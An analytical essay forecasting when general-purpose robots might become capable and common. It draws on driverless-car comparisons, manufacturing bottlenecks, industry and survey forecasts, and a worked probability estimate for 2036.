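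Robot sales help bring costs down whatever the robots are used for. Sales to theme parks and research laboratories fund some of the same learning as sales to warehouses, so cheap robot bodies could be available before partly capable robots do much useful work.

Finally, regulators and the public may accept robots more readily if they arrive in stages. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. A capable robot that appeared suddenly would probably face similar delays before it could work near the public, but these wouldn't stop a company from building one.

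### The case for sudden arrival

A robot that someone has to watch may save no labour. If a person can fold the laundry in 15 minutes and a robot takes 45, an owner who has to watch the robot spends half an hour more than they would folding the laundry themselves.

Even an unreliable robot is somewhat useful if the owner can leave while it works. If it fails 44% of the time, as Figure's robots did in unfamiliar homes, and each failure takes the owner ten minutes to fix, the robot saves an average of 15 − 0.44 × 10 = 10.6 minutes per 15-minute chore. At one chore a day and $20 an hour, that is worth about $1,300 a year, which is poor value for a $20,000 machine. A robot that did ten such chores a day and failed at 1% of them would save time worth about $18,000 a year.

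Most of that jump comes from the robot doing ten chores instead of one. Better reliability adds only about 40%, as long as the owner can leave the robot alone. But the owner can do that only if the robot's failures are harmless and it detects them. Household demand could therefore stay low for years and then rise very quickly.

Warehouses and factories are different because one helper can look after many robots, and each improvement makes a few more sites profitable. Todd expects "janky" robots to sell less well than ones that can truly replace a worker, but notes that warehouse robots don't need human dexterity. A comment in *Once robots can do physical jobs* suggests that humanoids could replace factory and construction workers even if they were half as fast at some tasks, often needed plugging in and wore out after a year.

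Whether partly capable robots would become common before fully capable ones depends on their price. A $220,000 robot that worked 6,000 hours before wearing out, at half a person's speed, would cost about $73 for each hour of human work it replaced. A $20,000 robot with the same lifespan and speed would cost about $7. Cheap hardware could make even poor robots common in factories, so they are much more likely to spread early there than in homes.

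The claim that partly capable robots would bring about fully capable ones has a more basic problem: robots can learn from people. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) points out that robots are already learning dexterous control from recordings of people operating machines remotely. Figure's Helix 2.5 learned mostly from videos of people doing chores, and general AI models have rapidly improved at controlling robot arms without needing a fleet of working robots. π0.7 did learn from robots' own attempts, but not from robots working for customers.

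Working robots could still matter for the last few percentage points of reliability. If the trend in Xiaomi's results holds, reaching 99% would take about 655 million hours of recordings. A million robots working 4,000 hours a year would record that much in two months. If reliability mainly requires more data, a large fleet is a cheap way to get it, provided the robots do varied work. If better models can learn the same skills from far less data, a company could build a capable robot before it had a large fleet. Nobody has tested which of these is true, though the answer probably matters more to the causal claim than anything else.

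A better model could also upgrade robots that people already own. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra leans towards thinking that robots' "brains" hold them back more than their bodies do. If so, many existing robots might have bodies that a capable model could use.

Those robot bodies wouldn't do much of the world's work at first. Estimates for 2024 to 2026 add up to roughly 70,000 humanoids. If every one could work 6,000 hours a year at human speed, they would do the work of about 210,000 full-time workers. Billions of people do physical jobs. Many of the 70,000 are also too small or lack suitable hands. So robots could become much more capable overnight without most employers seeing any change for a year or more.

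Some machines will be too old to upgrade. In a question quoted in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026), a shareholder wrote that Tesla has acknowledged that cars with its older Hardware 3 computer can't support unsupervised driving. The shareholder asked when owners would learn whether they could get a free replacement, and Tesla didn't answer. Robot owners could face the same problem if a new AI model needs more memory than the onboard computer has. A robot that can use a data centre for its slower decisions should last longer.

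### Automated driving

Waymo and Tesla took different approaches to driverless cars. Waymo offers driverless rides, but only in selected areas of certain cities. Tesla sells driver assistance that works in many more places but needs constant supervision, and it has recently begun removing the human from some of its own taxis.

Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September, bringing its total to 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It has roughly 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Tesla's 1.74 million active subscriptions to its "Full Self-Driving" software include people who bought it outright (Lambert 2026, *Tesla FSD ‘subscriptions’ hit 1.74M, counted the way Musk’s pay package wants*).

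Kothari gives the latest distances for both companies in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, although Tesla hasn't made clear whether its figure includes supervised driving. Lambert (2026) reports the plan for customers' cars in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi service | 14 cities | 6 metropolitan areas, one of them with safety drivers |
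| Scale | About 4,000 driverless cars | 1.74 million driver-assistance subscriptions |
| Autonomous miles | Over 200 million | Over 10 million, possibly including supervised miles |
| Next step | 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars from the second quarter of 2027, only in its taxi zones |

Waymo was giving 500,000 paid rides a week by March 2026, having doubled its ridership in less than a year, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. In September it gave about 357,000 a week in California alone. But Hubbard (2026) notes in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that the cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger, so a machine that does its job without help can still spend much of its time earning nothing.

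Waymo's driverless service arrived gradually, spreading from place to place, but it offers less support for the claim that selling partly capable robots leads to fully capable ones. Waymo spent years testing with safety drivers on its own payroll before it sold driverless rides, so it learned from real driving without first selling a limited product to the public. A robot company with enough money could test its robots the same way in rented homes.

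Tesla is a better test of whether selling a partly capable product helps a company reach full autonomy, because it has sold one widely. It has more than 400 subscriptions to its supervised driving system for every Waymo car, yet Waymo has driven far more miles without a driver. A large fleet of supervised machines evidently doesn't guarantee that its owner will reach full autonomy first. The comparison is imperfect, since Waymo's cars use laser sensors and detailed maps while Tesla relies mainly on cameras.

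Tesla may also catch up. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to over a million by 3 September. By late October the total was nearly 2 million.

Tesla's subscriptions also show that people will pay for automation they have to supervise. This is weaker evidence about household robots, because a driver has to sit in the car anyway, so supervising takes no extra time. People can leave a washing machine to run by itself, but they would have to spend time watching a robot that needed supervision.

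Driving is also a single task, done on roads with shared rules and markings, and removing the driver saves a whole person's labour. A household robot needs hundreds of skills, and its owner may still have to do whatever it can't. But a driving mistake can kill someone, while a badly folded towel does no harm. Companies could therefore release robots for chores where mistakes are harmless, even at a success rate far too low for a car.

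### Robot vacuums and factory arms

iRobot launched the Roomba vacuum in 2002. The IFR reports that companies sold almost 34.2 million consumer robots in 2025, mostly for household tasks, up 37% in a year. Robot vacuums became common long ago, and two decades of sales haven't turned them into general-purpose robots.

Robot vacuums had little chance of becoming general-purpose robots. A standard one has no arm, so no amount of experience could teach it to pick up a cup, and its maker could improve it for years without needing to solve that problem. A mobile manipulator running a vision-language-action model already has a body and a policy that could take on new tasks. The vacuum is a warning for companies that build a machine around one chore, but it is little evidence of how a flexible machine would develop if it started with only a few chores.

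Robot vacuums are more informative about demand. People buy them even though they get stuck on cables and miss corners, because they can clean while the owner is out and a failure rarely does worse than leave a patch of floor dirty. This fits the laundry example, in which the owner's freedom to leave mattered more than a high success rate.

Factory robots have an even longer history, and most still do specialised work. The International Federation of Robotics' (IFR) *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the number in use in 2025 at 5 million, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, and the IFR expects them to install 806,000 in 2029.

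Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, so Binder attributes their specialisation to the cost of programming every motion in advance. An arm that repeats a programmed path also has no policy that could learn from its work. Because today's robots do have one, the old arms are poor evidence that new robots will stay specialised. The old arms did create an industry that makes the precision gears humanoids now need.

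Factory arms are evidence that sales and field experience aren't enough by themselves to make robots general-purpose. Makers had both for decades, but arms stayed specialised because customers wanted the same weld done faster and more reliably. Warehouse customers could have the same effect on humanoids. If Digit's buyers only want boxes moved, Agility will have good commercial reasons to perfect that task.

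### If AI speeds up robotics

People did nearly all the research behind all of these machines. By doing more of the research, AI could shorten the time between partly capable and fully capable robots, perhaps enough that the partly capable ones never become common.

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate robots, since some of those jobs require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. Surgeons and submarine operators have used remotely controlled machines for decades, so competent control can make existing hardware very useful. Once AI supplied that control cheaply, investors would rush to build more robots. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks.

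General models are still far too slow to control a hand directly. This doesn't refute Binder's argument, because an AI that could do every remote job could presumably also do a robotics researcher's job and train a fast policy for the hand. But the argument then depends on AI much more capable than today's, which Binder accepts might arrive in 2030 or in 2050.

Physical testing would slow even a very good AI researcher. Suppose one round of improving a policy takes six weeks of design, coding and analysis and four weeks of trials on real robots. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the round takes 4.6 weeks instead of ten, so research goes only 2.2 times as fast. Better simulators and more test robots could also shorten the trials. Some tests are harder to speed up, such as bending a joint 20 million times, which takes 231 days of nonstop testing at one bend a second.

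Factories are the next limit. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new one takes at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although American companies could convert a car plant in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

Parts, especially precision gears, are a tighter limit. The world makes about 3 million suitable planetary gearboxes a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so current output would support only 500,000 humanoids a year even if humanoid makers bought every gearbox. Denain and Rivière expect gear production to quadruple by 2030 under normal conditions, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

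Todd's figures are much higher. Car makers use about 135 billion kg of material a year, so if half of that capacity went into 80 kg robots, they could make nearly a billion a year, perhaps within five years. But weight is the wrong measure, because a billion humanoids would need 6 billion planetary gearboxes, 2,000 times current output. Todd acknowledges that other parts might become the bottleneck, and that without car factories the same growth would take 17 years of annual doubling.

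A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How quickly could robots scale up* guesses, based on combat aircraft production in the Second World War, that humanoid robot output could grow about tenfold a year for a couple of years. Growth was slower in the wartime cases that Denain and Rivière collected, with American output rising 2.8-fold a year for fighter planes, 4.5-fold for tanks and 4.7-fold for synthetic rubber.

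They then imagine that demand surges at the end of 2027. They consider a production rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would need unusual luck. They assume that people run the expansion and that robots don't help build robots. Binder drops both assumptions and expects output to reach tens of millions within a few years.

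Raw materials are unlikely to stop this. Binder notes that mining is only about 1% of economic output, so even much higher mining costs would barely slow growth. Over a few years, though, a shortage of one processed material could hurt, as China's restrictions on magnets did.

AI could also learn more from each robot that companies build. If it learned ten times as much, that would be like 3.3 extra doublings of production, which would cut costs by about half on Todd's assumption. This gain would come only once, and costs would then fall at the old rate.

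Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine objections to the broader claim that AI could cause explosive economic growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They thought most were unlikely to be decisive, but that high confidence in explosive growth was also unwarranted. A similar view seems about right for robots. The objections about factories and gears are strong reasons to doubt that a billion robots could be built in five years, but they hardly rule out the first capable robot appearing suddenly, since building one takes only a few dozen good gears.

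Whether partly capable robots become common depends on how long they have before something better replaces them. If AI improved robot policies from partly to fully capable within 18 months, a Western factory begun at the start of that period wouldn't have opened by the end. Partly capable robots could then become common only if companies had already built them in large numbers. With five years or more, companies would have time to fill many warehouses and factories with them.

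The order may also differ between workplaces and homes. In warehouses and factories, partly capable robots will probably become common first. Households are more likely to own very few general-purpose robots until one can work safely while its owner is out, and then to want far more than manufacturers can make.

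## Estimating the chance of capable robots by 2036

People can disagree about what counts as "most tasks" or "near-human reliability", so to make an estimate, a forecaster should turn the definition of a capable robot into a test that two people would apply in the same way.

For example, one model of robot could have until 31 December 2036 to attempt 100 common household and light industrial tasks in places that outsiders choose and where its developers have collected no data. The robot passes if it succeeds at least 98% of the time on 80 of the tasks, takes no more than twice as long as a person and needs help less than once a day.

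The estimate depends on these numbers, and a forecaster who accepts 80% success could reasonably expect robots to pass years earlier. The test also doesn't require anyone to buy the robot, so a million-dollar prototype could pass it.

### How the parts depend on each other

To pass, the robot needs a good enough model, body and onboard computer, and it must behave in a way that lets people work with it. If people are going to own it, its price and safety must also be acceptable.

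How good each part has to be depends on the others. In Patel's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, an interview from September 2025, Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence gives an example. Traditional factory arms are expensive because they have to repeat a motion very precisely, but a robot that can see and correct its own errors can use cheaper joints. Levine paid $30,000 for each arm when he started his Berkeley laboratory, and Physical Intelligence's arms now cost about $3,000. Larger production runs also explain some of that drop.

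Better models can also make up for simple hands. According to Denain and Rivière, Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied this design, each humanoid could need three times as many precision gears. If a better model let a robot do the same chores with simple grippers, the robot would be cheaper and easier to mass-produce.

Other improvements conflict with each other. Patel points out that reaction speed, memory and model size all compete for the same computing power. A bigger chip drains the battery faster, and a bigger battery makes the robot heavier and more dangerous when it falls. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) observes that many companies are now introducing lightweight humanoids, probably for safety, but these are too weak to support an elderly person getting out of bed.

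Some events would affect every part at once. If investors lost interest, work on models, hands and chips would slow. If AI took over much of robotics research, all of this work could speed up.

### A worked example

The probabilities here are only for illustration. Suppose the model, the body, the computer and the robot's behaviour around people each have a 70% chance of being good enough by the end of 2036. If they are independent, the chance that all four are is:

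0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 ≈ 24%

Now suppose that a good enough model would raise the chance for the body to 85%, and for the computer and the behaviour to 90% each. The model could make up for simple hands, developers would design it to run on the chips they had, and it would also interpret people's requests. If the other three are independent of each other once the model works, the result doubles:

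0.70 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 48%

A forecaster can check whether these numbers are consistent. If the model and the computer each have a 70% chance overall, and the computer has a 90% chance when the model succeeds, then the computer has only a 23% chance when the model fails (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.23 ≈ 0.70). That seems too low, since chips will improve whether or not robot models do. It's therefore usually easier to estimate only how likely each part is if the model works, and leave out the overall figures.

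Another problem with multiplying the parts as if they were independent is that the answer depends on how many parts are listed. Adding price and safety as two more conditions at 70% each would reduce the 24% to 12%. Some of that drop is justified, because the robot would have to meet more requirements. But a forecaster could get the same drop by splitting the body into hands, joints and battery and giving each 70%, even though the requirements would be the same.

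Ignoring the weakest part is just as misleading. Suppose the model, the computer and the behaviour each have a 90% chance of being good enough, but the hands have only a 30% chance. The average is 75%, yet the chance that all four are good enough can't be more than 30%. To justify a higher limit, someone impressed by fast progress in AI models would have to show that better models make the hands' job easier, or that better hands are likely.

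In the 48% example, if a robot that passed the test had a 75% chance of being affordable and safe enough to own, the chance of a capable robot that people could use would be 36%.

### What people in the industry predict

Most of the specific forecasts come from people who gain if others believe them. Jungco reports the predictions of two Chinese executives, and Scientific American quotes NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. An undated brief by the consultancy Bain includes investment figures up to 2024, so its five-year forecast probably ends around 2030.

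| Forecaster | Made in | What they predict | When | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Levine, Physical Intelligence | September 2025 | A robot runs a house as well as a human housekeeper | Median of 2030 | Co-founded a company that makes robot models |
| Jensen Huang, NVIDIA | March 2025 | Useful general-purpose humanoids | A few years, and less than five | Sells computers for robots |
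| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | August 2026 | About 80% task success in unfamiliar places | 2028–29 if things go well, 2031–36 at the latest | Sells humanoids |
| Wang He, Galbot | Reported August 2026 | 70% to 80% of everyday tasks without special training | About 2028 | Founded a robot company |
| Bain | About 2025 | A wide range of physical tasks, at a cost that rivals or beats human labour | Within five years | Advises companies on new technology |
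| Rodney Brooks, Robust.AI | March 2025 | Deployed robots remain far less dexterous than people | Beyond 2036 | Sells wheeled warehouse robots |

Levine and Brooks disagree mainly about whether building capable robots requires new ideas. Levine thinks researchers have roughly the pieces they need and must combine them, though he says this can be as hard as inventing something new. His date also assumes some luck. Brooks thinks developers are collecting the wrong data because it leaves out touch. He estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration. If capable robots depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, 2036 is probably too early to expect them.

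The 2026 experiments with touch sensors favour Levine's view, because robots learned to use touch with fairly ordinary methods. Brooks also accepts that deployed robots may become much more dexterous by 2036, which might be enough for most chores.

Wang Xingxing's milestone falls well short of the bar. A robot with an 80% success rate would fail at two chores a day if it did ten, and going from 80% to 98% could take longer than reaching 80% did. Wang calls AI models the industry's main bottleneck. That view favors his company, Unitree, which is known for its hardware, but he also admits that Unitree is behind in putting such models to practical use, so he isn't simply promoting his own products.

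Bain expects robots to take on "a meaningful share of physical jobs" within three to five years, but tells most companies it is too soon to spend much on them.

### Surveys of researchers

Surveys collect forecasts from people with less commercial interest in robots, though few cover physical work. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports predictions that machine-learning researchers made in 2019.

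| Task | Median chance within 10 years | Median chance within 20 years | People who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | 55% | 92% | 16 |
| Assembling LEGO | 58% | 85% | 22 |

The samples were tiny, and individual ten-year answers for laundry ranged from 10% to 100%. Doing one task is also far easier than doing most of them.

A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers put the chance at 50% by 2047. A capable robot has to do only most tasks in two kinds of work, so it should come sooner. In the survey a year earlier, that date was 2060, and an estimate that moved 13 years in one year is too unstable to settle whether capable robots will exist by 2036.

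*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys are sensitive to how researchers word the questions and who chooses to answer. In an earlier survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), only 21% of the people contacted replied. They had all published at machine-learning conferences, so many probably knew little about robot hardware such as gears and hands.

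The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports an expert panel's forecast of when AI will outperform top professionals in every non-physical job. Such an AI could also do robotics research. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it would exist before 2100 and, if so, a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039. But AI could greatly speed up robotics before reaching that level, so 20% is probably too low for the chance of a large speed-up.

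### Prediction platforms

Metaculus (2024), a website that combines many people's predictions, hosts a question on when someone will develop a reliable and general household robot. In October 2025 the median of 53 forecasters was August 2032, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from April 2029 to June 2038. If the probability rises steadily between these dates, the chance of such a robot is about 30% by the end of 2029 and 69% by the end of 2036.

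Bettors on Manifold, who mostly use play money, were more optimistic. In December 2025, the site's market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* put the chance of one before 2030 at 49%, down from 67% in January. The two sites differ by almost 20 percentage points on such similar questions, which suggests that neither figure is precise.

Forecasts also depend on the details of the question. Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a robot that could change a nappy until July 2041, nine years after their date for a general household robot. They evidently thought a robot could be general without doing every job in the house. *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, a Metaculus question about industrial work, had a median forecast of August 2030 as of June 2026, from only 19 forecasters.

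Metaculus's 69% forecast is higher than the worked example's 48% partly because the Metaculus question leaves out industrial work. The forecast came from a small group more than a year ago, before general AI models learned to operate robots.

### Forecasts of sales

Selling a million robots wouldn't show that they could pass the test, and a robot that passes might sell slowly. A speaker in Asterisk describes visiting a university to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch. They worked so well that he wrote an article suggesting they would soon be everywhere. Six years later, the company is far bigger, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no major hardware breakthrough.

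Sales forecasts also contradict each other. Bank of America expects companies to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030, according to Fortune (2026). At a constant growth rate, that comes to about 2.4 million humanoids for all uses over the five years. But in October 2025, the forecast in Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) was that 3.47 million would be sold before 2031 for household tasks alone.

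Some company leaders expect far more. Brooks cites a humanoid maker's chief executive who said robots would be in 10% of US households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, more than five times Bank of America's worldwide total.

Cheap robots seem more likely than capable ones. Bank of America expects the cost of parts for a Chinese-made humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to below $17,000 by 2030. In July 2026, Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* gave a 74% chance that a robot able to learn new tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030, up from about 42% the previous October. The question's title doesn't specify how reliably the robot must work.

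### How earlier forecasts turned out

Companies have often missed their production targets. Agility designed its factory to make 10,000 robots a year, but Denain and Rivière estimated in April 2026 that it was making 150 to 500. According to O'Brien, Elon Musk said in 2022 that people could probably buy an Optimus "within three to five years", meaning between 2025 and 2027. By October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for sales to US consumers was May 2029, and forecasters gave Tesla an 18% chance of mass-producing humanoids by the end of 2027.

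Bank of America's forecast for 2026 may also be too high. By Counterpoint's count, companies would have to ship about 52,000 humanoids in the fourth quarter to reach it, more than three times the third quarter's total. By the Chinese industry body's higher count, companies could plausibly reach it.

People have underestimated what robots can be made to do in demonstrations. A robot completed most of Benjie Holson's household tasks much sooner than he expected. In the 2019 survey, the median researcher gave AI a 5% chance of doing well in the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for students, within ten years. The researchers thought folding laundry would be far easier, but robots still do it slowly, while AI now solves much harder problems than the Putnam's.

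Brooks has published and scored his predictions every year since 2018, which few other forecasters do. He judges that they have held up well and were, if anything, "a little too optimistic". But in many of them he predicts only that something won't happen before a certain year. A forecaster can build a good record with such predictions without being able to tell when the event will happen.

One of Brooks's 2018 predictions concerned robots that could get around almost any US home, with its stairs and clutter. He expected no laboratory demonstration before 2026, no expensive product before 2030 and no affordable one before 2035. In July 2026, he wrote that there had still been no such demonstration, and that companies were filming on movie sets presented as homes. Figure's trial in 30 rented homes two months later partly addresses his criticism, but it didn't test robots on stairs or in badly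 cluttered rooms.

This record is a reason to trust forecasts of new abilities more than forecasts of production or sales. It is weaker evidence about reliability, because Holson's challenge and the Putnam both rewarded a good performance on one occasion, while a household robot has to work every day.

### What should change the estimate

Figure's trial, which had a failure rate of 44% on three chores, gives a starting point for measuring progress. To reach 2% by the end of 2036, the failure rate would have to halve about every 2.3 years, which would bring it to about 22% by the end of 2028. If it halved every year, it would be about 9% by the end of 2028 and reach 2% in early 2031. If it halved every three years, it would be about 26% by the end of 2028 and wouldn't reach 2% until 2040.

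The other thresholds in the table are rougher judgements. All are for the end of 2028.

| Measurement | Latest result | Raise the estimate if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar chores in unseen homes | 56% on three chores | At least 90% on ten chores, in homes that outsiders choose | Below 75% on the same three |
| Chores the robot hasn't practised, in unseen homes | Only small tests | At least 60% across 30 chores | Below 30% |
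| RoboDojo's physical tasks | 12.8% in July 2026 | Above 70% | Below 35% |
| Human help at customers' sites | Companies rarely publish it | Less than one stoppage per ten robot-hours, on several kinds of job | More than one per robot-hour |
| Working life of jointed hands | No good public figures | 5,000 hours of real work | Under 500 hours |
| Time a general AI model takes per decision | About 40 seconds in Galbot's walking test | Under 2 seconds, with no loss of success | Over 15 seconds |
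| Safety near people | Digit 5 awaiting certification | Independent certifiers approve a walking humanoid for work without barriers | They have approved none |

A forecaster should decide in advance how much each result would matter. Take the 48% from the worked example, and suppose that robots reach the 90% mark in 60% of futures where capable robots arrive by the end of 2036, but in only 20% of futures where they don't. If robots reach the mark, the estimate should rise to:

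(0.48 × 0.60) / (0.48 × 0.60 + 0.52 × 0.20) ≈ 73%

If they miss it, the same method gives 32%.

Repeating this calculation for every row would overcount the evidence, because some of the results are related. One better model could improve the top three results together, so they should count for less than three independent successes. Longer-lasting hands and an independent safety certificate would add more evidence, because a better model alone is unlikely to produce either.
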